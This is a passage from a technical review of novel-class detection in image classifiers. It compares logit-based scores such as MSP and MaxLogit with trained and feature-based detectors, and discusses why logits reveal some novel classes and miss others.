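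Their experiments with other datasets are more encouraging for trained detectors. They first fitted the detector, with transformed copies, to tell correctly classified STL-10 images from misclassified ones. On a mixture of STL-10 images and house numbers, its AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.818 for the MSP. When they added CIFAR-100 images as novel examples, the AUROC on the same test rose to 0.898. When they fitted on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.818 to 0.860. Two other classifiers also showed gains in both directions, the smallest being 0.012. So what a detector learns from one kind of outlier can help it detect another, at least when both come from outside the familiar dataset.

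### A separate threshold for each class

Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class is one of the smallest changes to the single-threshold method, and it needs no novel examples. With MaxLogit, for example, we take the held-out familiar images that the classifier labels "cat", set a threshold that 95% of them score above, and do the same for "dog" and "truck".

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) compared this with a single threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar images. The unfamiliar images came from other datasets. The table gives the MaxLogit results.

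| Classifier | False alarms by class, single threshold | Unfamiliar images missed, single threshold | Unfamiliar images missed, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.5–8.8% | 39% | 42% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 0–24.1% | 33% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0–16.2% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0–27.1% | 57% | 65% |

With a single threshold, some traffic signs cause no false alarms, while another causes them in almost a quarter of its images, so the overall rate depends on how often each sign appears. With a separate threshold for each class, every class has a false alarm rate near 5%, and the overall rate changes little when the mix of familiar classes changes.

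The reported false-alarm rates probably vary too little across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their standard deviation is 0.03 percentage points, but with about 1,000 new test images per class, chance alone would make it about 0.7 points. Guarrera and colleagues therefore seem to have counted false alarms on the same images they used to set the thresholds.

Using a separate threshold for each predicted class makes the detector stricter for some classes and more lenient for others, but doesn't consistently improve detection. The average share of missed images changes by only two or three percentage points on three of the four classifiers, and rises by eight on ImageNet. Guarrera and colleagues warn that a threshold isn't meaningful for a class with few images. If a class has 50 images, for example, its 5% cutoff depends on the two or three lowest scores.

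### Learning the shape of the familiar logits

Guarrera and colleagues also tested two detectors that learn from whole lists of logits. A nearest-neighbor detector flags an image if its logits lie far from those of familiar images, and a one-class SVM draws a boundary around the familiar logits. Neither uses unfamiliar images for fitting. But to find the best performance the detectors could reach, they chose the detectors' settings using familiar and unfamiliar images from the same distributions as the test. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each detector missed with a single threshold.

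| Classifier | MSP | MaxLogit | Nearest neighbors | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 57% | 39% | 35% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 54% | 39% | 32% | 35% |
| House numbers, WideResNet | 9% | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| Traffic signs, AlexNet | 50% | 33% | 49% | 83% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 79% | 73% | 77% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 77% | 72% | 81% | 79% |

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, the nearest-neighbor detector misses 22 percentage points fewer of the unfamiliar images than the MSP does. MaxLogit, which requires no training, misses 18 points fewer than the MSP, so the nearest-neighbor detector improves on MaxLogit by only 4 points.

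The nearest-neighbor detector's remaining advantage over MaxLogit on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from images that look nothing like a new CIFAR-10 class. It misses 25% of house numbers, compared with 35% for MaxLogit, and 28% of drawings of anime faces, compared with 38%. On photographs of other animals, the unfamiliar set closest to a novel class, it misses 63%, slightly more than MaxLogit's 61%.

Both learned detectors do worse than MaxLogit on traffic signs and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, Guarrera and colleagues reused the settings from CIFAR-10, so part of the gap may come from poor settings. The number of classes probably matters too, because familiar images can spread out much more in a space of 43 or 100 logits than in a space of ten. In the OD-test, most detectors were also much less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, although the two datasets have the same number of images of the same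 size.

### Combining many scores

The largest gain for a trained detector comes from species recognition. *COOD* combines 19 scores with a random forest, a set of decision trees that each apply a series of thresholds to the scores and then vote. One of the paper's classifiers distinguishes 972 kinds of Norwegian vertebrates with 86.3% accuracy. For this classifier, the paper tests the forest on vertebrates that don't live in Norway, other Norwegian organisms such as plants and insects, and ImageNet pictures without organisms.

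Each detector's threshold was set to flag 1% of the familiar images that the classifier labels correctly. The table shows the share of each group that each detector flagged at that threshold.

| Images | MSP | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates from outside Norway | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Other Norwegian organisms | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet pictures without organisms | 55.3% | 94.6% |
| Familiar, but badly misclassified with high confidence | 8.1% | 15.1% |
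| Familiar, other misclassified images | 35.3% | 36.3% |

The forest catches more than twice as many foreign vertebrates as the MSP. With 230 of them in the test, the standard error is about three percentage points, far too small to explain a gap of 37. The forest flagged about 4.3% of all familiar images, including misclassified ones, and the MSP about 3.7%, so the forest's advantage doesn't come from flagging many more familiar images.

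This doesn't show that a trained detector on logits would do as well. Only two of the 19 scores, the MSP and the MSP at a temperature of 2, depend on the logits alone. The others use the features before the logits, or the most similar training images and their labels. One of the new scores, for example, measures the distance in the tree of life between the species predicted by the classifier and the species predicted from the nearest training images. Hogeweg and colleagues estimated that the MSP at a temperature of 2 contributed most to the forest's decisions for the Norwegian vertebrates, followed by a score that averages the classifier's probabilities with those from the nearest neighbors. So the logits were useful, but we don't know how much of the gain a forest would keep with only the two logit scores.

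Hogeweg and colleagues also trained the forest on the kinds of novelty it would be tested on, using 80% of the images in each unfamiliar set for training and the rest for testing. They report 1,123 images and 1,123 novel classes for foreign vertebrates, which suggests one photograph per species. If so, the species in the test were new to the forest. But photographs of animals from outside Norway may also differ from the familiar images in background or photographer, and the forest could have learned to use those differences.

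Training on foreign vertebrates still makes sense for a species app. The developers know that users will travel and photograph animals missing from the Norwegian list, and they can collect examples. A developer who can't predict which novel classes will appear has less reason to expect a similar gain.

### Why fitting adds little

Bahat and Shakhnarovich's neural detector for STL-10 has about 5,500 weights, enough to approximate the MSP, the largest logit, the gap between the top two logits and many intermediate rules. It still detected novel classes no better than the MSP. The top five logits may contain little useful information beyond what the MSP captures, or they may contain more that training on the stand-in classes didn't teach the detector to use. Detection improved with almost the same design when the detector received the logits of transformed copies, which suggests that its input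 was at least part of the limitation.

A detector trained on easy stand-in classes can miss harder novel ones, even if it has only one number to learn. As before, suppose the top logit has a mean of 9 on familiar images and a standard deviation of 1.5 within every class. If the only stand-in class has a mean of 4, logistic regression puts the boundary at 6.5. The detector then flags 95% of new images from the stand-in class and only 5% of familiar images, so it appears to work very well. But it flags only 25% of images from a harder novel class with a mean of 7.5.

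Resetting the threshold on familiar validation images would correct this mistake, as it does when the fitting data are unbalanced.

A detector with two features can make a worse mistake. Suppose familiar images have an average top logit of 9 and an average gap of 5 between the top two logits. The stand-in class resembles two familiar classes at once, so its top logit also averages 9 but its gap averages only 1. The detector learns to flag small gaps and ignore the top logit, which doesn't distinguish the two groups. Now suppose a novel class weakly resembles one familiar class, with an average top logit of 5 and an average gap of 4.5. Its gap is almost the same as that of familiar images, so the detector accepts most images of the novel class. Changing the detector's threshold would not fix this, but MaxLogit would easily separate the novel class from the familiar ones.

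MaxLogit avoids this kind of error because its formula is fixed, but it also can't use the gap when the gap would help. Penalizing a trained detector's weights more strongly doesn't give it the same protection, because the penalty shrinks both weights regardless of which feature will matter for the next novel class.

More images of the same stand-in classes wouldn't help much either. If novel classes have different average top logits, with a standard deviation of σ_b between classes and σ_w between images of one class, then the average over m stand-in classes with n images each has a variance of

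σ_b²/m + σ_w²/(mn)

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. If σ_b = 1 and σ_w = 1.5, the standard error is 0.71 with 5,000 images from each of two classes. It falls to 0.32 with 50 images from each of ten classes, which is a twentieth as many images in total. With a limited budget for novel examples, it is therefore better to collect a few images from each of many classes.

The formula assumes that the stand-ins are a random sample of the novel classes that will appear later. If the stand-ins are all animals and the next novel class is a vehicle, adding more animals won't remove the error. The poor results on unknown classes in the ImageNet tests by Bisgin and colleagues are consistent with this.

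### The comparison these studies leave open

None of these studies compares logistic regression, a linear SVM and a threshold on the same logits, using withheld classes and equal numbers of familiar and novel images.

The nested leave-one-class-out procedure could directly compare trained detectors with simple thresholds. Each detector would receive the same sorted logits and the same stand-in classes, and misclassified familiar images would count as familiar. The thresholds should include MaxLogit as well as the MSP. Otherwise a trained detector could do better only because it uses the overall level of the logits, which MaxLogit already uses without fitting.

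## Why do logits reveal novel classes, and which ones do they miss?

A novel object usually lacks some of the features that support each familiar class, so its largest logit tends to be low. Dietterich and Guyer call this explanation the *familiarity hypothesis*. It holds that a detector such as MaxLogit succeeds mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, not that something new is present. If so, the detector may mistakenly flag a dog that is mostly hidden behind a fence as novel, and accept a fox that stands next to a dog as familiar.

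### How a missing feature lowers the logit

The logit of class k is a weighted sum of the features, and each feature zⱼ contributes wₖⱼzⱼ to it. The table shows, with invented weights and features, how the fox from the first section could get its logit of 4 for "dog".

| Feature | Weight for "dog" | Typical dog: feature | Typical dog: contribution | Fox: feature | Fox: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
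| Fur | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long muzzle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Floppy ears | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red color | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Logit** | | | **8** | | **4** |

The fox's logit is lower only because the fox has no floppy ears. Its red coat activates a feature, perhaps one that helps to recognize trucks, but that feature has no weight for "dog". The white tip of its tail isn't in the table. Telling cats, dogs and trucks apart never required a feature for it, so the network may not have learned one.

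Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats were later almost blind to lines in the other direction.

### Do novel objects activate fewer features?

The first evidence comes from the *feature norm*, the length of the feature list treated as a vector. Vaze and colleagues tracked it while they trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes, and images from the other four classes ended up with much smaller norms. The norm alone worked well as a novelty score. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) attributes such differences to training, which increases the norms of the training images.

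A small norm could come from a few very weak features or from a general decline across features. To find out which, Dietterich and Guyer counted the features above a threshold in their own network, also trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of familiar classes had about ten features above 1, compared with about six for images of novel classes. The novel images had fewer features above every threshold except the lowest.

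The pattern doesn't hold for every network. PostMax, one of the scores that van den Bergh and colleagues tested, divides the largest logit by the feature norm because its developers found that novel images had *larger* norms on large datasets. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports no consistent direction, since some familiar classes have smaller norms than novel images and others have larger ones.

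This is a problem for the claim that novel objects activate fewer features overall, but less of a problem for the explanation of the logits, because the norm includes every feature while a logit depends mostly on the features with large weights for one class. If the fox in the table had a brighter red coat, it would have a larger norm than the dog and still get a logit of 4.

The hypothesis also predicts that MaxLogit should outperform the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary. This adjustment is the same for every class, so the distance can't give extra weight to the features that matter for a particular class, such as "dog". In Dietterich and Guyer's test on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.540, compared with 0.757 for MaxLogit.

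However, the distance may have failed because it depends on the norm of an image's feature vector. In an experiment in *Mahalanobis++* (2025), the Mahalanobis detector accepted all unfamiliar images when their features were halved, and also when every feature was set to zero. The detector can therefore accept an unfamiliar image with few active features because its features have a small norm. Scaling all feature vectors to the same norm greatly improved detection for several networks.

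### The blurred-object experiment

Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background, which norms and counts don't show. They used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs in which people have outlined the objects, and kept those with a single object. To have enough pictures for training, they added about 295,000 from ImageNet. They treated eight classes, including dogs, boats and trains, as familiar and seven, including cats, buses and sofas, as novel.

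They then made a copy of each photograph in which they strongly blurred the object and left the background sharp. If zᵢⱼ is feature j in photograph i and z̃ᵢⱼ is the same feature in the blurred copy, the average of

zᵢⱼ − z̃ᵢⱼ

over the photographs of a familiar class shows how feature j responds to objects of that class. When the average is above 0.02, blurring weakens the feature, so it normally signals that some part of the object is *present*. When the average is below −0.02, blurring strengthens the feature, so it signals that something is *absent*. Each kind of feature can have a positive or a negative weight for the class, which gives four types.

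Next, they took each novel photograph and compared every feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution for familiar photographs of the predicted class. These are the results for the novel photograph with the lowest top logit:

| What the feature signals | Weight for the predicted class | Reduction in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the object is present | Positive | 6.23 |
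| Something is absent | Negative | 1.11 |
| Part of the object is present | Negative | 0.13 |
| Something is absent | Positive | 0.05 |

The first type accounts for 83% of the total. A single photograph chosen for its extreme score is weak evidence, but the same type of feature also produced nearly all the variation in MaxLogit across the 857 novel photographs.

The third type of feature in the table, which a novel object activates and which counts *against* a known class, had almost no effect. If a bus had got a low "train" logit mainly because it activated such features, the experiment would have contradicted the hypothesis. However, the evidence comes from one network and one choice of novel classes, and the blurring left each object's outline visible, so the method may have missed features that respond to shape.

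### A familiar object that is hard to see

If the detector responds to missing familiar features, hiding a familiar object should make it look novel. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred photographs. The AUROC was 0.671 when the familiar and novel objects were both sharp. When they blurred only the familiar objects, it fell to 0.540 (95% confidence interval 0.509 to 0.571), so the detector could barely tell a blurred familiar object, such as a dog, from a sharp novel one, such as a cat.

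The result agrees with the prediction but doesn't strongly support the hypothesis, because a detector that responded to new patterns might also flag an object with a large blurred patch. Blurring the whole object also hides more of it than most real obstructions would. A dog with only its legs hidden would keep many of its features, and the experiment doesn't show how quickly detection gets worse as more of the object disappears.

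### A novel object next to a familiar one

Suppose a photograph shows a fox and a dog. The dog's fur, muzzle and floppy ears raise the "dog" logit to about 8, so MaxLogit accepts the picture. The fox can't lower that logit much unless it activates features that count against "dog", and the PASCAL experiment suggests such features have little effect.

Dietterich and Guyer argue that this failure occurs but did not test it, and they removed photographs with several objects from the PASCAL data. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately, which would work only if the object finder also detected objects of novel classes.

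Two *familiar* objects in one picture cause the opposite error. A picture of a dog on a sofa, for example, can get a low MSP even though nothing in it is new. Li and colleagues tested how well several logit-based scores could separate photographs of novel classes from ImageNet photographs that people had given more than one label. The AUROC was only around 0.6.

### A novel class that shares features

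The familiarity hypothesis implies that a detector will miss a novel class that has enough familiar features. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs overlapped almost completely with its features for cats in a two-dimensional plot.

The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. This test did not include a logit-based score, but logits are computed from the features, so two images with the same features also have the same logits. Bisgin and colleagues point out that no later adjustment of the scores can undo such an overlap.

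Similarly, in the PASCAL experiment, the features that normally signal part of the object were more active in the most familiar-looking novel photographs than in an average familiar photograph. Rabinowitz and colleagues, for example, picked one ImageNet class and the 40 novel images that a large transformer trained on ImageNet most confidently assigned to it. The average top logit was 8.14 for these images and 8.96 for 40 images that belonged to the class.

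*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports a related pattern in cross-dataset tests of a handwritten-digit classifier. Other handwritten characters were harder to detect than noise, which the paper attributes to the familiar content they share with digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel found the opposite with the MSP, which detected handwritten characters better than noise. So images that look nothing like the training data to a person can still activate familiar features.

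Dietterich and Guyer predict that someone could also hide a novel object deliberately, because small, calculated changes to the pixels could easily raise one logit, but they didn't test this either.

### Are the features or the score at fault?

When a detector misses a novel class, the network may not have learned the features that set this class apart, or the score may not use them. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) separates the two causes with an "oracle", a random forest trained on the network's features with the labels "familiar" and "novel". Because the oracle learns from labelled novel examples, which no real detector has, it estimates how much information the features contain about whether an image is novel.

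Garrepalli then trained the network itself on all the classes, including the novel ones, and fitted a new oracle to its features. He used two kinds of oracle. For networks trained with an ordinary softmax, the table shows the AUROC of the better oracle on each dataset.

| | CIFAR-10, 6 familiar and 4 novel classes | CIFAR-100, 80 familiar and 20 novel classes |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
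| Oracle, same features | 0.905 | 0.803 |
| Oracle, features trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.822 |

On both datasets, switching from MaxLogit to the oracle improves detection more than switching to better features does. Garrepalli concludes that the scores need more work than the features, but adds that the low oracle result on CIFAR-100 suggests that features also need to improve when there are many familiar classes. With more familiar classes, a novel class is more likely to share features with one of them.

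A detector that uses only logits cannot close the whole gap, because Garrepalli's networks compute 512 features and the CIFAR-10 classifier reduces them to six logits.

A detector that uses the features directly may not be able to close the gap either, because the most useful features depend on which novel classes appear. On ImageNet, Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated familiar images from a given set of unfamiliar ones, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel classes made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants. The oracle's advantage thus comes largely from advance information about which novel classes to expect.

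Detection improves slowly as networks get better. Li and colleagues also fitted an oracle to a very large network pretrained on images from the internet, and the oracle's AUROC on novel ImageNet classes was still below 0.95. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is too strong because their oracle was linear and a more flexible one might extract more information from the same features.

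### Using the features that the logits ignore

Rabinowitz and colleagues accept the familiarity hypothesis as a description of existing detectors but argue that a detector can do better. Their *attenuation hypothesis* concerns the many weights close to zero. For each class, these weights suppress features that are useful only for other classes, like the red color in the fox example. A novel object may activate such features in unexpected ways, but that class's logit barely reflects this.

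Their score, COSTARR, uses two lists for each image, the features and the features multiplied by the weights of the predicted class. It joins the lists, computes the cosine similarity between the result and the average for training images of that class, and multiplies this similarity by the largest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The fox's red coat would affect the first list even though it adds nothing to the logit.

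The table shows results for ImageNet classifiers on the novel classes in NINCO. The measure is the area under a curve that combines correct classification with the rejection of novel images.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Hiera-H (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 0.625 | 0.706 |
| MSP | 0.664 | 0.760 |
| Similarity of the weighted features only | 0.365 | 0.807 |
| Similarity of the plain features only | 0.681 | 0.809 |
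| Similarity of both | 0.690 | 0.809 |
| COSTARR (both, times the logit) | 0.699 | 0.812 |

COSTARR clearly beats both simple scores, so the features contain useful information that the largest logit misses. The evidence that both lists are needed is weaker. On the transformer, plain features alone score the same as both lists together to three decimals. The very low 0.365 may partly reflect classification errors, because the versions without the logit also choose the class by similarity.

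The experiment also does not prove that COSTARR detects the presence of something new. An image's similarity to the class average falls both when it has an unexpected feature and when it lacks an expected one.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) tries to measure novelty more directly, for anomaly detection. It models the part of an image that the familiar features don't explain, and treats a large unexplained part as a sign of something new. Using this measure alongside the familiar features reduced missed anomalies.

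### Training on extra classes

One can also give the network better features. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that training on additional classes would help, even if nobody needs the classifier to recognize them. They drew ten familiar and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100 at random, then trained one network on the ten familiar classes and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the novelty score was the negative of the largest logit among the ten familiar classes, so detection did not use the other 80 logits.

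The AUROC, averaged over five random draws, rose from 0.757 to 0.886. This gain is several times the largest difference between MaxLogit and the MSP in the same paper.

The features also became more specialized. With ordinary training, most were active on 30–50% of familiar images, and none on fewer than 20%. With the extra classes, many were active much less often, including five that were active on at most 2% of familiar images. Specialized features should make it easier to notice when an expected feature is missing. For example, a feature for floppy ears is more useful for rejecting foxes than one for fur, because foxes have fur too. Novel images still activated fewer features than familiar ones, as the hypothesis predicts.

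However, the second network trained on nine times as many images, which could have improved its features regardless of what the images showed. The extra classes probably also included close relatives of the novel ones, since CIFAR-100 consists of groups of similar classes. If the network trains on wolves as an extra class, it learns to give them a low "dog" logit, and it may then give foxes a low "dog" logit too. Training one network with extra classes that resemble the novel ones, and another with an equal number that don't, would show how much the resemblance matters.

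The result doesn't necessarily contradict Garrepalli's view that more classes make detection harder. His 80 classes all count as familiar, so a novel image can be accepted by resembling any of them. Dietterich and Guyer's 80 extra classes help the network learn features, but an image isn't accepted for resembling one of them.

### Label smoothing

The choice of training target changes the logits as well. In ordinary training, the target probability is 100% for the correct class, and the loss keeps falling as the correct logit moves further ahead of the others. *Label smoothing* takes a share α of this probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The loss is then lowest at a finite gap between the correct logit and the others,

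log((1 − α + α/K) / (α/K))

With ten classes and α = 0.1, this gap is 4.5, and a larger α makes it smaller. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), strong smoothing shrank the range of the logits from about 20 to 1.2.

A smaller range doesn't by itself harm a detector. If every logit were 16 times smaller, MaxLogit would rank the images in the same order. The ranking changes only if smoothing affects some images more than others.

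It does so during training, as we can see by writing the smoothed loss as the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

α(ℓ_correct − average logit)

The penalty pushes the largest logit down with a strength of α(1 − 1/K) when the classifier is right, because that logit is also the correct one. When the classifier is wrong, the largest logit appears only in the average, so the penalty pushes it up slightly, by α/K. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) derives this difference and finds that, with smoothing, misclassified images tend to have a higher top logit than correctly classified images with the same MSP. The paper studies errors on familiar classes, but if novel images behave like those errors, smoothing would also make them harder to detect with MaxLogit. *MaxSup* (2025) proposes to remove the imbalance by penalizing the largest logit whether or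 not it belongs to the correct class.

Experiments disagree on whether label smoothing helps detect unfamiliar images. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that it always made detection worse, especially with a larger α, even though it improved accuracy. But Vaze and colleagues got a higher AUROC with MaxLogit on TinyImageNet when they added label smoothing together with a warm-up period. The warm-up may have caused their gain. The 2020 tests also took their unfamiliar images from other datasets, so the two results may be about different problems.

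The effect of label smoothing could also depend on the detector. According to *Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), smoothing improves a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. Before thresholding the logits, it therefore makes sense to train the classifier with and without smoothing and compare the two on classes withheld from training.

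### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues think that none of these changes fixes the underlying problem. Logit-based scores still measure doubt about which familiar label fits, not whether any of them does. Feature-based methods test whether the image is atypical, which is also different from testing whether any familiar label fits.

They illustrate the difference between atypical and novel inputs with a single number in place of an image. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel values follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of −3 is very unusual for a familiar input but even more unusual for a novel one, so it is almost certainly familiar. A value of 2 is less unusual for a familiar input than −3, but much more likely to be novel. Even a perfect model of the familiar data would wrongly rank −3 as more novel than 2, because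 the correct ranking also depends on how novel values are distributed.

More training data from the familiar classes wouldn't help either. Some researchers train several networks and use their disagreement as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues point out that unlimited familiar data would remove the uncertainty about which network is right, but novel classes would still exist. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from adding measures of uncertainty to features that detect familiarity.

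Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with thresholds that accept 95% of familiar images. MSP, MaxLogit, energy and a fourth logit-based score each missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. On pictures of striped textures, all the scores they tried did about as well as guessing. ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so stripes may activate features that support those classes, though this explanation is untested.

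The objection is right about what the scores measure, but the scores can still be useful. An AUROC of 0.886 on withheld classes means that missing familiarity often accompanies novelty. This relationship fails for stripes, for dogs after training on cats, and probably for foxes next to dogs, and an average over random novel classes can hide such cases. Li and colleagues themselves recommend pretraining on many classes if a classifier must be used for detection, which is close to Dietterich and Guyer's advice to train on extra classes.

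Dietterich and Guyer also suggest a detector that would look for novelty more directly. It would learn to find regions of a picture that seem to contain an object of any class, then treat a region as novel if it activates few familiar features. Such a detector could flag the fox even with a dog beside it, but they leave it to future research.
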